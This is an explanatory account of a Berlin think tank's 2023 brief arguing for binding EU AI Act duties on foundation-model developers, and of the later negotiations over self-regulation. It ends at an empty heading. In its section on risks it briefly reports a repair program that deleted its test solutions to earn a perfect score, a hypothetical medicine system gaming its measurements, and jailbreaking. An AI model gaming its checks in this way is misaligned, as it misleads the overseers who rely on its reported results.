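# Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now Interface) on foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

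## The think tank and the AI Act before July 2023

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a technology-policy think tank in Berlin, has called itself Interface since 2024. In July 2023 it published a policy brief by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert in favour of direct legal rules for the developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The EU institutions were then negotiating the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and which became law in 2024. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, had each settled on amendments, and the three institutions were about to work out a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues.

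The vocabulary was unsettled at the time. Parliament wrote "foundation model" for what *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) calls a general purpose AI model. The Council wrote about "general purpose AI systems", which are built on such models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the model GPT-4. In EU law, a provider is the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. A downstream developer builds an application on a model that someone else made.

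### SNV in 2023

SNV was founded in 2008. According to Interface, it grew out of the financial crisis and the conviction that government, business, academia and civil society needed to work together, and it began to focus on technology in 2015. Although "Stiftung" means foundation, SNV was a non-profit association with nine members and was funded by grants and donations.

SNV's entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), dates from the same month as the brief. For 2022 it lists four public grants totalling roughly half a million euros, from the federal commissioner for culture and media, the Foreign Office, the German development agency GIZ and the Dutch economics ministry. It also lists four private donations of more than 20,000 euros each, totalling about 200,000 euros. The Robert Bosch Stiftung gave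 nearly half of that, and the rest came from Siemens and the foundations of the software company Datev and the chemicals company Evonik. Stiftung Mercator, a large private foundation, is not among the 2022 donors in the register, though Wolfgang Rohe of Mercator sits on Interface's advisory board.

Interface's stated rule is to accept no money from companies directly affected by the policies it works on, and very little from business at all. None of its 2022 donors developed general-purpose models. The donation from Siemens is harder to reconcile with the rule because the company sells industrial products that contain AI, but at between 20,001 and 30,000 euros it was small compared with the public grants.

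SNV also did some work that counted as lobbying under the register's definition. Its staff talked to members of the Bundestag and ministry officials about its publications and appeared as experts before committees. It reported spending between 110,001 and 120,000 euros on this work in 2022.

The public grants paid for work on semiconductors, cybersecurity and, closest to AI, how outsiders might audit the recommender algorithms of internet platforms. None was for work on general-purpose models. The clearest forerunner of the brief is an article Küspert and two co-authors wrote for another institute in February 2023, five months earlier.

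Stiftung Neue Verantwortung changed its name to Interface the year after the brief. The organisation says the new name reflects its international focus and is easier for its growing audience outside Germany to pronounce.

### A law about products with a purpose

The Commission modelled its 2021 draft on EU product-safety law, which holds manufacturers responsible for their finished products and starts from each product's intended use. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, imposing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, and requiring some disclosure for certain others. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis published after the December 2023 political agreement.

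This scheme relied throughout on a system's intended purpose. Putting a system into service meant supplying it for first use "for its intended purpose", and misuse meant use that departed from that purpose. A company that changed the intended purpose of someone else's high-risk system took over the provider's duties.

GPT-4 runs ChatGPT, and Maham and Küspert point out that the language-learning app Duolingo also uses it. A firm could also build a contract-drafting tool on GPT-4, similar to their example from the legal company Robin AI, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Under the 2021 draft, the chatbot's provider would have had to make sure that users knew they were dealing with a machine. The tutoring app could have become high-risk if schools used it to assess pupils, while the contract tool would probably have carried no special duties. These classifications make sense for the three applications,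 but they don't cover GPT-4 itself, which has no intended purpose in the draft's sense. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) likewise argues that a technology without a specific purpose can't be assigned to a risk category.

This would matter less if the companies downstream could deal with the model's faults themselves, as the Commission seems to have assumed. Its draft mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" only in a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law), which said only that they should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers of finished systems. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected whoever built a high-risk system to obtain the information it needed from its suppliers. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying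 images. The assumption was reasonable for those models, but it is much less so for a tutoring company that rents access to GPT-4. If the training data contain a bias, all three products may inherit it, and the model's developer has no duty to look for the cause, even though it is the only company that can get at it.

Engler and Renda (2022) had made a broader version of this criticism at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, ten months before SNV's brief. They argued that the draft assumed a linear process in which a single company places a system on the market and is responsible for it, and they described seven other ways companies might share the work.

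### The Council's answer of December 2022

The Council took up the problem first, but its approach changed when the presidency, which rotates every six months, passed from Slovenia to France. Slovenia had proposed explicitly excluding general-purpose AI, whereas France wrote a separate title for it. The French draft of May (Council of the EU, 2022) defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. The definition therefore still depended on the provider's intention, but more loosely.

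Under the Czech presidency, the ministers agreed on a position on 6 December 2022. According to the press release from the Council of the EU (2022), certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk one, but not directly. The Commission would first have to specify how the requirements would apply in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts later under powers granted in the law. Before that, it would have to consult, carry out an impact assessment, and take account of technical feasibility and market developments.

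The ministers were not reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six days earlier, on 30 November. As Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* records, these provisions had not changed since a Czech compromise text of late September.

Postponing the details avoided conflict among governments whose views were diverging, but it left unclear what model developers would have to do. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, objected that this question was too important to companies to be left to an administrative body. Bitkom also disagreed with the logic of the Council's approach, so it was not asking for stricter rules. Its view that the legislature should decide was nonetheless close to the position Parliament later took.

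A second, more serious weakness was that the Council's rules applied only to high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that a provider could have escaped them by excluding such uses in its terms of use. If OpenAI had forbidden high-risk uses of GPT-4, for example, the duties would no longer have applied, even though the model, its training data and its faults would have been unchanged. The rules would also have done little about harm unrelated to a listed high-risk use, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write phishing emails.

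### The value-chain article of February 2023

*The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) dates from between the two positions. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and stated that the views were their own. It is therefore evidence of what Küspert thought before the brief, not of an SNV position.

The article is about how control is divided between the "upstream" company that trains a model and the "downstream" company that sells an application. This depends on how the upstream company releases the model. It can offer an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then set conditions of access, watch for patterns of misuse and cut customers off. The customer gets a working model without needing to own the computing power, but may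 not be able to evaluate or retrain it properly. The upstream company can instead release the model as open source. Anyone with the computers to run it can then download it, inspect its parameters (the numerical values produced by training) and change them, and the original developer loses control over what happens next.

Küspert and colleagues' best illustration is a pair of image generators. OpenAI offered DALL-E through an API, while Stability AI and RunwayML released Stable Diffusion, a very similar model, as open source. A law based only on the technology would treat the two alike, even though different companies were able to prevent harm in each case. Küspert and colleagues considered neither approach clearly better. An API allows for more safeguards but concentrates control in the most powerful companies. Open release spreads control but had already led to racist and sexist images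 and copyright lawsuits.

They also noted that GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was already used in more than 600 apps covering over 100 intended purposes. This range of uses fit poorly with a law that expected each product to have one purpose.

What should legislators do about it? The article is more a list of problems than a programme. It raises five:

- how to define general-purpose AI;
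- how to tell volunteer open-source projects from companies that open-source a model for profit;
- how to write rules that survive new business models;
- how to give regulators enough technical expertise;
- how to hear the people whom the technology affects.

The paper does take a position on the third point. It argues that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a developer releases its model, since different requirements would distort the market, and that only the methods of compliance and enforcement should vary.

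Maham and Küspert's July brief cites the article for two ideas. The first is that a general-purpose model is the "building block" of many single-purpose systems. The second is that a few developers control access to their models and support for them, so everyone downstream has to accept their decisions. Anyone who accepts both ideas has a reason to place duties on the developer as well as on the seller of the finished application. The article did not draw that conclusion. It called regulation through a one-size-fits-all regime such as the AI Act "highly challenging" and suggested that a temporary code of conduct might be needed while methods of measuring generality matured. By July, after Parliament had voted, Maham and Küspert were calling the Act an essential cornerstone.

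### Parliament's foundation-model duties of June 2023

Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, later than the Council and half a year after ChatGPT's release. The text passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU's Official Journal printed the adopted text the following January as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Its definition of a foundation model no longer depends on the provider's intended use and instead covers any model that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

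A new Article 28b set out the duties. Before putting a foundation model on the market, its provider would have had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate the risks it could reasonably foresee, both before and during development, whether these threatened people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the environment, or democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, which included checks for unsuitable sources and for bias;
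- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and verify these through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
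- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

In the registration entry, providers had to describe the data sources, the computing power and training time, and the model's capabilities, limits and test results. They had to name any risks they had left unmitigated and explain why. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content came from an AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

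Article 28b applied whether the provider sold the model through an API, embedded it in a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. Küspert and colleagues had argued for this principle in February, though the resemblance does not prove that they influenced the vote. Parliament's reasoning was also close to theirs. In a recital, it justified the duties by the downstream provider's lack of control over the model's development and the resulting "power imbalance".

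Article 28b names independent experts only as one example of an appropriate method. Another recital says that outside auditing of such models was still under development, so for the time being compliance with these legal duties would have depended largely on developers' internal assessments. Parliament's text would also have given the smallest developer of a foundation model the same list of duties as OpenAI. It defines "large training runs" as those above a very high threshold of computing power, without giving a figure, but Article 28b does not use the term.

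According to a Council of the EU paper comparing the two positions, they differed mainly in timing and legal form. Parliament wanted to regulate the model before anyone built it into a system, with the requirements set in the law itself. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements afterwards. For GPT-4 and its three products, Parliament's version would have given OpenAI the same duties regardless of what the chatbot, the tutoring app and the contract tool did. Under the Council's version, OpenAI would have had to wait for the Commission before knowing its duties.

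## The July 2023 policy brief and its case for binding rules

Maham and Küspert published their brief on 20 July 2023, five weeks after Parliament's vote. Maham directed SNV's work on AI and data science, and Küspert was a fellow there during a stay at the University of Oxford. According to the acknowledgements, Stiftung Mercator supported the programme under which they wrote the brief.

More than half of the brief's 47 pages describe risks. The case against leaving those risks to the industry takes up one paragraph near the end and relies on earlier points about how the models work and who controls them.

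### Nine risks in three groups

Maham and Küspert sort the risks by source rather than severity, into three groups of three. Risks from unreliability can arise even when everyone involved means well, because the model itself may fail. Misuse risks come from people who use a model to do harm. Systemic risks arise because so few companies develop such models and so many people adopt them at once, which means that even a model that works perfectly and is never misused may harm society.

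The first kind of unreliability the brief discusses is discrimination. A model trained on internet data picks up the stereotypes in that data. In a Bloomberg experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion, only 7 per cent of the pictures of doctors appeared to show women, although women make up 39 per cent of doctors in the United States. For judges, the figures were 3 and 34 per cent.

The next category covers false statements and true ones that violate someone's privacy. Meta took its science model Galactica offline three days after launch because it made up facts, formulas and articles. Other models have reproduced phone numbers and medical documents from their training data, and a developer can't simply search a trained neural network for a name and delete it.

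The last of these risks is accidents. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code, was scored on how closely its output matched a set of sample solutions. It learned to delete the files with the solutions and output nothing, which earned it a perfect score. A system that doses medicine could make the same kind of error by giving a surge just before each measurement instead of keeping the level steady. According to the brief, such failures raise concerns about catastrophic or even existential risks if models become more capable and act more independently.

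The misuse group covers cyber crime, biological weapons and politics. A general-purpose model can help fraudsters produce messages that lure victims and fake websites for them to land on. Criminals had also used ChatGPT to help write malicious software, but Maham and Küspert are unsure how much this matters, since cheap malware was already available. They worry that a model could give laypeople access to expert knowledge about biological weapons. They cite researchers whose AI model generated known chemical warfare agents within hours, along with new molecules that might be even more toxic. Political misuse includes surveillance and disinformation. The Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 US presidential election had a budget of more than a million dollars a month, and a language model could make such campaigns much cheaper.

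The first systemic risk is concentrated economic power. In 2023, Meta, Microsoft with its partner OpenAI, and Alphabet with Google DeepMind and its investee Anthropic dominated the development of these models. Companies that wanted to run applications on them often needed cloud computing, a market led by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The authors expected most of the profits to go to model developers and application providers, which could widen inequality within and between countries.

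They call the second systemic risk "ideological homogenization". Developers retrain their models to follow certain values, and the choices of a few companies reach users worldwide. When Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps are bad, it listed reasons against them, but when asked why they are good, it gave arguments for both sides. The last risk is that society can't adapt as fast as the models spread. Schools, for example, quickly banned ChatGPT because teachers struggled to tell students' work from the chatbot's.

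In the brief, "systemic" refers to harms caused by concentrated development and rapid adoption. An engineered pandemic would count as misuse and a catastrophic loss of control as an accident, however many people they affected. The final Act instead uses the word for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

The evidence for the nine risks is uneven. Bloomberg's figures directly measure the bias in question. The biosecurity examples are weaker, since one concerns chemical warfare agents rather than biological weapons, and another, AlphaFold, predicts protein structures and is not a general-purpose model. A study of an agent built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that planned and carried out scientific experiments is more relevant, as is OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4 could shorten the search for public but hard-to-find information. On accidents, Maham and Küspert admit that nobody had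 yet deployed general-purpose models in critical large-scale settings, so they had to extrapolate from smaller incidents. The rent-cap test was a single comparison that Maham had posted on Twitter. They also cite a study that is better evidence, in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire were consistently closest to the Green party's positions over several trials.

Maham and Küspert tell policymakers to weigh and prioritise the nine risks, but they give no probabilities and do not rank the risks themselves. The brief therefore does not show a ministry with limited money which risks to tackle first.

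### From the risks to direct rules

The argument for binding the developers by law has roughly six steps:

1. Nobody yet has a method for making general-purpose models behave reliably as intended.
2. Applications inherit flaws from the model they run on, so one flaw can reach thousands of applications.
3. The companies that build these applications lack the information and the access to remove such a flaw.
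4. The few developers of the models may be the only ones who can reduce it effectively, because they have the access, the expertise and enough information about the training.
5. If the developers govern themselves, they may neglect harm to users, to downstream companies or to society.
6. The law should therefore place duties directly on the developers.

The numbering and the final "therefore" are a reconstruction. Maham and Küspert write that one should not expect the industry to handle the risks adequately through self-governance. A paragraph later, they endorse the AI Act because it sets direct rules.

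The skewed pictures of doctors show how the steps fit together. Suppose a developer offers an image model with the same bias as Stable Diffusion, but only through an API, and a publisher uses it to illustrate careers brochures for schools. Each picture of a doctor looks fine by itself, and the bias only becomes visible when somebody generates a few hundred and counts the women. If the publisher does this, it can ask for a woman in every second request, but that corrects only the pictures of doctors, not those of judges or any other profession it hasn't checked. It can't inspect the training images or freely retrain the model. An advertising agency or picture-book publisher using the same model would have to discover the problem for itself.

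The developer could count once, change the training data or retrain the finished model, and improve the pictures for all three customers. But it would have to pay for this, while the harm falls mainly on girls who read the brochures and have no contract with anyone in the chain. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that a company's decisions impose on outsiders. Maham and Küspert don't use the term, but their worry about self-governance follows the same reasoning.

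The first step has good support, including from a developer, Anthropic, which had written that "we do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well". Testing can't make up for this, because nobody can try every combination of text and images, and a model that behaves well on one input may not do so on a similar one. Users had found odd strings of characters, known as glitch tokens, that made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it otherwise handled easily.

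This raises a difficulty for the rest of the argument, because the law can't sensibly require developers to make a model reliable if nobody can. It can require them to look for faults, reduce the ones they find and disclose the others, which is close to what Parliament had voted for. The argument works if "fixing" a flaw means reducing it rather than guaranteeing safe behaviour, and the brief claims only that developers may be able to mitigate risks.

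To show how widely flaws could spread, Maham and Küspert relied on an online market map that listed about 300 applications in January 2023 and over 800 in July. They thought it plausible that the true number already exceeded a thousand, and elsewhere in the brief they wrote of "potentially thousands". The increase is a rough guide to the market's growth, because the map's editors may also have added products that already existed. The argument hardly depends on the exact figure, since no single downstream company can solve a flaw shared by 800 applications for all the others.

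Maham and Küspert also give examples of AI progressing faster than predicted. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that AI would reach 13 per cent accuracy on a set of mathematical problems by mid-2022, and it reached 50 per cent. The brief's only reference for the two figures is a post from 2021, which can document the forecast but not the result. They also mention an Oxford computer scientist who wrote in a book of early 2021 that understanding a story and answering questions about it was "nowhere near solved", about two years before models could do it. The consultancy McKinsey had shortened the time frame of some of its 2017 predictions from decades to a few years.

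The experts had been too cautious in all of these cases, but the cases concern ability rather than harm, so they do not show that any of the nine risks is likely. They do support the brief's warning against "overfitting to the concerns of today", since legislators who wrote rules only for the faults of ChatGPT in 2023 would soon have had to rewrite them.

### Where the argument is thin

Maham and Küspert give the least evidence for their claim that developers would neglect harm to others, which is the claim opponents of binding rules were most likely to dispute. In the passage on accidents, they argue that competition can push companies or countries to use models that are not fully reliable and to reduce human oversight. This is plausible, but they cite no case in which a developer promised safeguards and failed to provide them, and they draw no comparison with self-regulation in other industries.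 They mention voluntary commitments only as a proposed interim measure until the Act applied, which they expected to take two to three years.

One of the brief's own examples counts against the need for binding rules. Meta withdrew Galactica within three days, though no AI law required it to. Critics could see that the model was inventing articles, and Meta's reputation suffered immediately. Self-governance is less likely to work for the biased brochures, because the harm is spread over many readers and shows up only in statistics. The argument for legal duties is therefore stronger for harms the public can't easily see than for embarrassing mistakes.

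It also fits some parts of the risk map better than others. The six steps apply almost unchanged to inherited flaws, which belong to the unreliability group. They apply in part to misuse, since a developer that offers its model through an API can build in safeguards and cut off abusers, though users can get around the safeguards with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking). The steps fit the systemic risks least well. OpenAI could test GPT-4 thoroughly and still be one of a handful of companies on which everyone else depended, and better testing would not give schools more time to adapt.

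Open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, whose parameters anyone can download, complicate the third and fourth steps. If the publisher of the brochures had run Stable Diffusion on its own computers, it could have retrained the model on a more balanced set of pictures, given enough skill and computing power. The original developer would no longer have been the only one able to reduce the bias. The developer also could not have corrected copies that other people had already downloaded.

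In a much more serious case described in the brief, a man reportedly died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot built on an open-source model from the developer EleutherAI. Whoever built the chatbot had access to the model's parameters and could have changed both the model and the product around it, so it is hard to argue that only EleutherAI could have acted.

Maham and Küspert were aware of part of this. They write that misuse is difficult to address once people can easily download a model. They also note that developers of open-source models still decide how much to reveal about the training data and process, so some dependence on them remains. But they do not adjust their argument accordingly. For open-weight models, the argument supports duties before release, when the developer still has the only copy, better than it supports duties to repair a model afterwards.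 It also gives a reason to regulate the companies that modify such models.

### What the brief asked for

Maham and Küspert quote the duties Parliament had already adopted for foundation models, from reducing foreseeable risks to involving independent experts in evaluation, and present them as the "current obligations proposed". They also quote Parliament's plan for an AI Office that would monitor these models and report every year on their development, spread and use. They clearly approve of these measures, but they draft no amendments of their own and do not say which duties matter most or how an authority should check compliance.

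The policy brief does not propose a threshold of computing power above which stricter rules would apply. It comes close to the reasoning for one, stating that capabilities, "and thus risks", grow with model size, that larger models need more computing power to train, and that frontier models "require careful consideration". A chart shows the rise in training computation since 2017. But a footnote adds that better data and algorithms also improve models, and that experts disagree about whether the relationship between size and capability will last. The brief also does not divide models into tiers with different duties, or suggest an exemption or special obligations for open-source models.

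What they add to Parliament's position is the view that the Act would be necessary but insufficient. Their further suggestions are:

- teaching decision-makers and the public about AI;
- redistribution;
- an industrial policy that favours trustworthy AI;
- money for research into the ethics and safety of AI;
- agreements between countries, since the technology affects the whole world.

These measures address the parts of the risk map that duties on developers can't. Redistribution responds to unequal profits, for instance, and education to the speed of adoption. But the authors say only that further action "could include" them, and give no budgets, responsible institutions or order of priority. The closest they come to a timetable is hoping that the next European Commission, in office from 2024 to 2029, would make general-purpose AI a strategic focus.

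### Use by other researchers

Gstrein and colleagues use the brief's three groups of risks in the introduction to their 2024 article on the AI Act to explain why general-purpose AI might need rules. They cite only the executive summary (pages 2 to 5) and add some material of their own. For example, they add attacks on the AI systems themselves to the misuse group and a study of political bias in 14 language models to the systemic risks group.

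*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collects published classifications of AI risk. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and the brief was number 52. The original search produced 43 documents, so the brief was probably among the 22 that the researchers later added on the recommendation of experts. It is not one of the 20 most cited documents, although that ranking omits several reports that Google Scholar did not index.

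The team compared the documents using 24 types of risk in seven domains. It found nine of the types in the brief, against a median of eight, and six of the domains. These counts understate what the brief covers. The team recorded nothing in the privacy and security domain, although Maham and Küspert have a category called "Misinformation and Privacy Violations", and nothing under AI systems that pursue their own goals, which the brief discusses at some length in the passage on accidents. Perhaps the coders classified the nine named categories and not everything written under them.

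Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote the repository and led the work on *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), so these two uses of the brief are not entirely independent. Uuk and colleagues checked the brief and seven other papers to find search terms for a review of the academic literature. The brief is not among the 86 documents they reviewed. Reports were eligible, but the team searched three databases of mainly academic and legal publications, which may well not include a think tank's policy brief. Their taxonomy adopts the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it includes biological weapons and loss of control, which Maham and Küspert had placed in their other two groups.

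## The autumn 2023 dispute over self-regulation

Less than four months after Maham and Küspert published their brief, a dispute over whether the industry could regulate itself nearly stopped the AI Act.

### From three tiers to a deadlock

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. It proposed three tiers of rules for the trilogue on 24 October. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, outlines the proposal. All foundation-model developers would have had to meet certain transparency requirements. Developers of "very capable" models would have had to meet further requirements, and Spain wanted to identify these models by their training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The third tier was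 for general-purpose systems with large numbers of registered business or retail users.

An agreement seemed close. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for every foundation model. Spain followed with a draft text on 5 November. The main dispute was then over who should decide which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

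Then France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a technical meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dates the breakdown to 10 November, but Kohn and van Neerven date the meeting to 9 November. Both accounts attribute the change of position to pressure from national AI companies, above all Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral.

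The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no penalties at first. Euractiv (2023) reported that the governments would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches of the code, an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. "This is a declaration of war," a parliament official told the outlet.

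On 19 November the Commission tried to mediate with a text that kept the tiers but softened the duties. Meanwhile, supporters of binding rules made their case publicly. On 26 November Atomium, a European science and democracy NGO, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz that companies left to regulate themselves might put profits ahead of public safety. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports the letter and a YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI, in which more than two-thirds of the 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain supported regulating foundation models.

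On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. They warned that if the Act left out foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". The Dutch magazine Computable also reported on an open letter, possibly the same one, in which scientists including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio opposed the German and French position.

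The same day, Spain sent the member states' ambassadors a revised proposal, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It would have required all developers of general-purpose models to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream companies, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have had to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model would normally fall into this category if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

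Developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. The three governments wanted a code in place of legal duties. Under the Spanish text, a company that rejected the code would still have had those duties and would have needed to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

### Whether the risk lies in the use

The three governments mainly argued that the risks come from the application of AI systems, not from the technology itself. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, backed them on 23 November in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), adding that a model's developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, also wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications.

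SNV's July argument is a good answer in cases where applications inherit their flaws from the model. For example, regulators would be unlikely to classify the careers brochures with the biased pictures as high-risk, because producing brochures is a harmless use. The three governments accepted part of this argument when they asked developers to publish bias studies, which would be pointless if all the risk lay in the use.

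The German AI Association went further, arguing that without proper documentation from model developers, downstream companies would face liability they could not manage. Only the richest developers could afford to promise their customers protection from such claims, which would strengthen their hold on the market. The association therefore supported clearly defined minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of model developers. Although it said it agreed with the governments, its position on this point was closer to SNV's.

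Bitkom's point about foresight is harder to answer. Parliament's text covered only reasonably foreseeable risks, and nobody was proposing a duty to prevent every harm. But it is still unclear how much a developer should foresee when a company it does not know builds a product on its model, and the brief does not specify where the developer's responsibility ends and the downstream company's begins.

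At a press briefing on 7 December, published as Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, compared a model developer to a supplier of clay, who has to make sure that the clay isn't toxic because other people will make vases and ashtrays from it. She said the potters and their customers remain responsible for what they do with the clay. She added that if a technology has so many uses that its maker can't estimate the risks, that is a reason to consider it high-risk by definition.

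### Model size as a measure of risk

Bitkom called the tiers a wrong turn because they relied on model size, which it said was no measure of risk. The European AI Forum likewise argued that the number of FLOP used in training had no bearing on a model's potential risk and did not correlate with its capabilities. It added that legislators would have to keep updating any fixed threshold and that companies could easily get around it.

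These objections apply more to Spain's proposal than to the brief, whose argument about inherited flaws covers models of any size. But Maham and Küspert did link risk to size, so they disagreed with the Forum about whether risk generally rises with size. The Forum overstated its case on capability, since more computation had generally produced more capable models. Its case on risk was stronger, because the skewed pictures of doctors came from Stable Diffusion, a much smaller model than GPT-4.

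Spain's November text dealt with some of the practical problems. The Commission could update the thresholds and designate models below them, and the developer of a model above them could argue that it was an exception. The right level for the compute threshold remained in dispute. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at the 7 December briefing that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably exclude GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day. He preferred 10^24, a hundred times lower, and wanted cybersecurity and safety duties even for models below the threshold.

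The brief would not have helped a negotiator choose between the two figures. The criterion of 10,000 business users is closer to the brief's focus on how widely a model spreads.

### Who would bear the cost

The European AI Forum expected the Spanish proposal to raise companies' operating costs significantly and delay their market entry. The German AI Association feared that European developers would have to disclose trade secrets and would fall behind foreign competitors because of prohibitive costs. Bitkom said companies and experts might leave Europe, but none of the three groups gave a figure.

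The duties would have applied to any model that OpenAI or Aleph Alpha put on the EU market, so European firms would have been at a disadvantage there mainly if the same paperwork was a greater burden for small companies. The brief contains no cost estimate. Hacker cited a new calculation by the think tank The Future Society, which put the cost of complying with Parliament's rules at about 1 per cent of the development cost of a top model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which he said cost around 60 million euros to develop, that is roughly 600,000 euros.

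Aleph Alpha could have afforded such a sum, since Kohn and van Neerven report that it had recently received funding commitments of 500 million dollars. The estimate is less reassuring for developers of much cheaper models, because documentation and testing costs may not fall in proportion to the cost of the model.

Bareis argues that self-regulation would also have moved the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models. SNV's point about downstream companies' lack of access supports his argument. The governments were therefore also deciding which European companies would pay these costs.

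Rules that discouraged small developers could worsen the concentration of economic power that SNV's brief warns about. Maham and Küspert did not discuss this side effect or propose lighter duties for small firms.

The European AI Forum proposed to make the duties depend on openness instead. Every developer would document its model, test it internally and cooperate with the authorities. Developers that published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would have to let vetted outsiders test the models before release and independent auditors check them afterwards. Closed models such as GPT-4 would have faced stricter outside checks than under Parliament's text. Aleph Alpha had thus endorsed binding duties in October, a few weeks before the three governments backed self-regulation under what Bareis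 describes as pressure from Aleph Alpha and others.

### Whether a code of conduct would hold

Hacker gave an example, missing from the brief, of a company abandoning a voluntary commitment. He said Twitter simply withdrew from self-regulation when Elon Musk no longer felt like taking part. Hacker expected regulators to be equally powerless if a model developer did the same.

Bareis dismissed the three governments' plan as lofty principles with no outside checks and no sanctions. This is a little unfair, because their paper allowed for penalties later. But under the procedure Euractiv described, a developer could have broken the code repeatedly before the EU created a system of sanctions. The plan therefore offered little protection against harms that the public can't easily see.

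### SNV and other supporters of binding rules

Web searches found no statement on the self-regulation proposal by SNV, Maham or Küspert between October and December 2023. The closest result was Maham's appearance for SNV on a panel about the European AI ecosystem at the DLD AI Summit 2023, listed in DLD's *Pegah Maham*.

The brief also does not appear in Spain's explanatory note of 28 November to the ambassadors, or in the statements from Bitkom, the German AI Association and the European AI Forum. Its absence is weak evidence about its influence, because such documents seldom cite think tanks and negotiators may have read it without mentioning it.

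The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had made much more detailed demands in the same month as SNV's brief. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, drafted wording for the Act and wanted Parliament's duties to apply to all general-purpose systems, including those that no other company builds on. They feared that developers might otherwise escape the rules by keeping European firms from using their models. They also asked for assessment by outside bodies and for "know-your-customer" checks, in which a developer finds out how its business customers intend to use the model and restricts their access if they create a risk.

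Like the institute, Maham and Küspert distrusted self-governance and wanted to impose duties on the developer, but they did not call for compulsory outside assessment or customer checks.

Daniel Privitera, who headed the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), said in an interview with Visser (2023) in *AI Act*, published on 24 November, that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He also argued that letting US developers write their own rules would harm Europe. His position partly addresses the worry about small European firms, most of which would have escaped the strict rules. The drawback is that weaker models can also pass on flaws.

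### The agreement of 8 December

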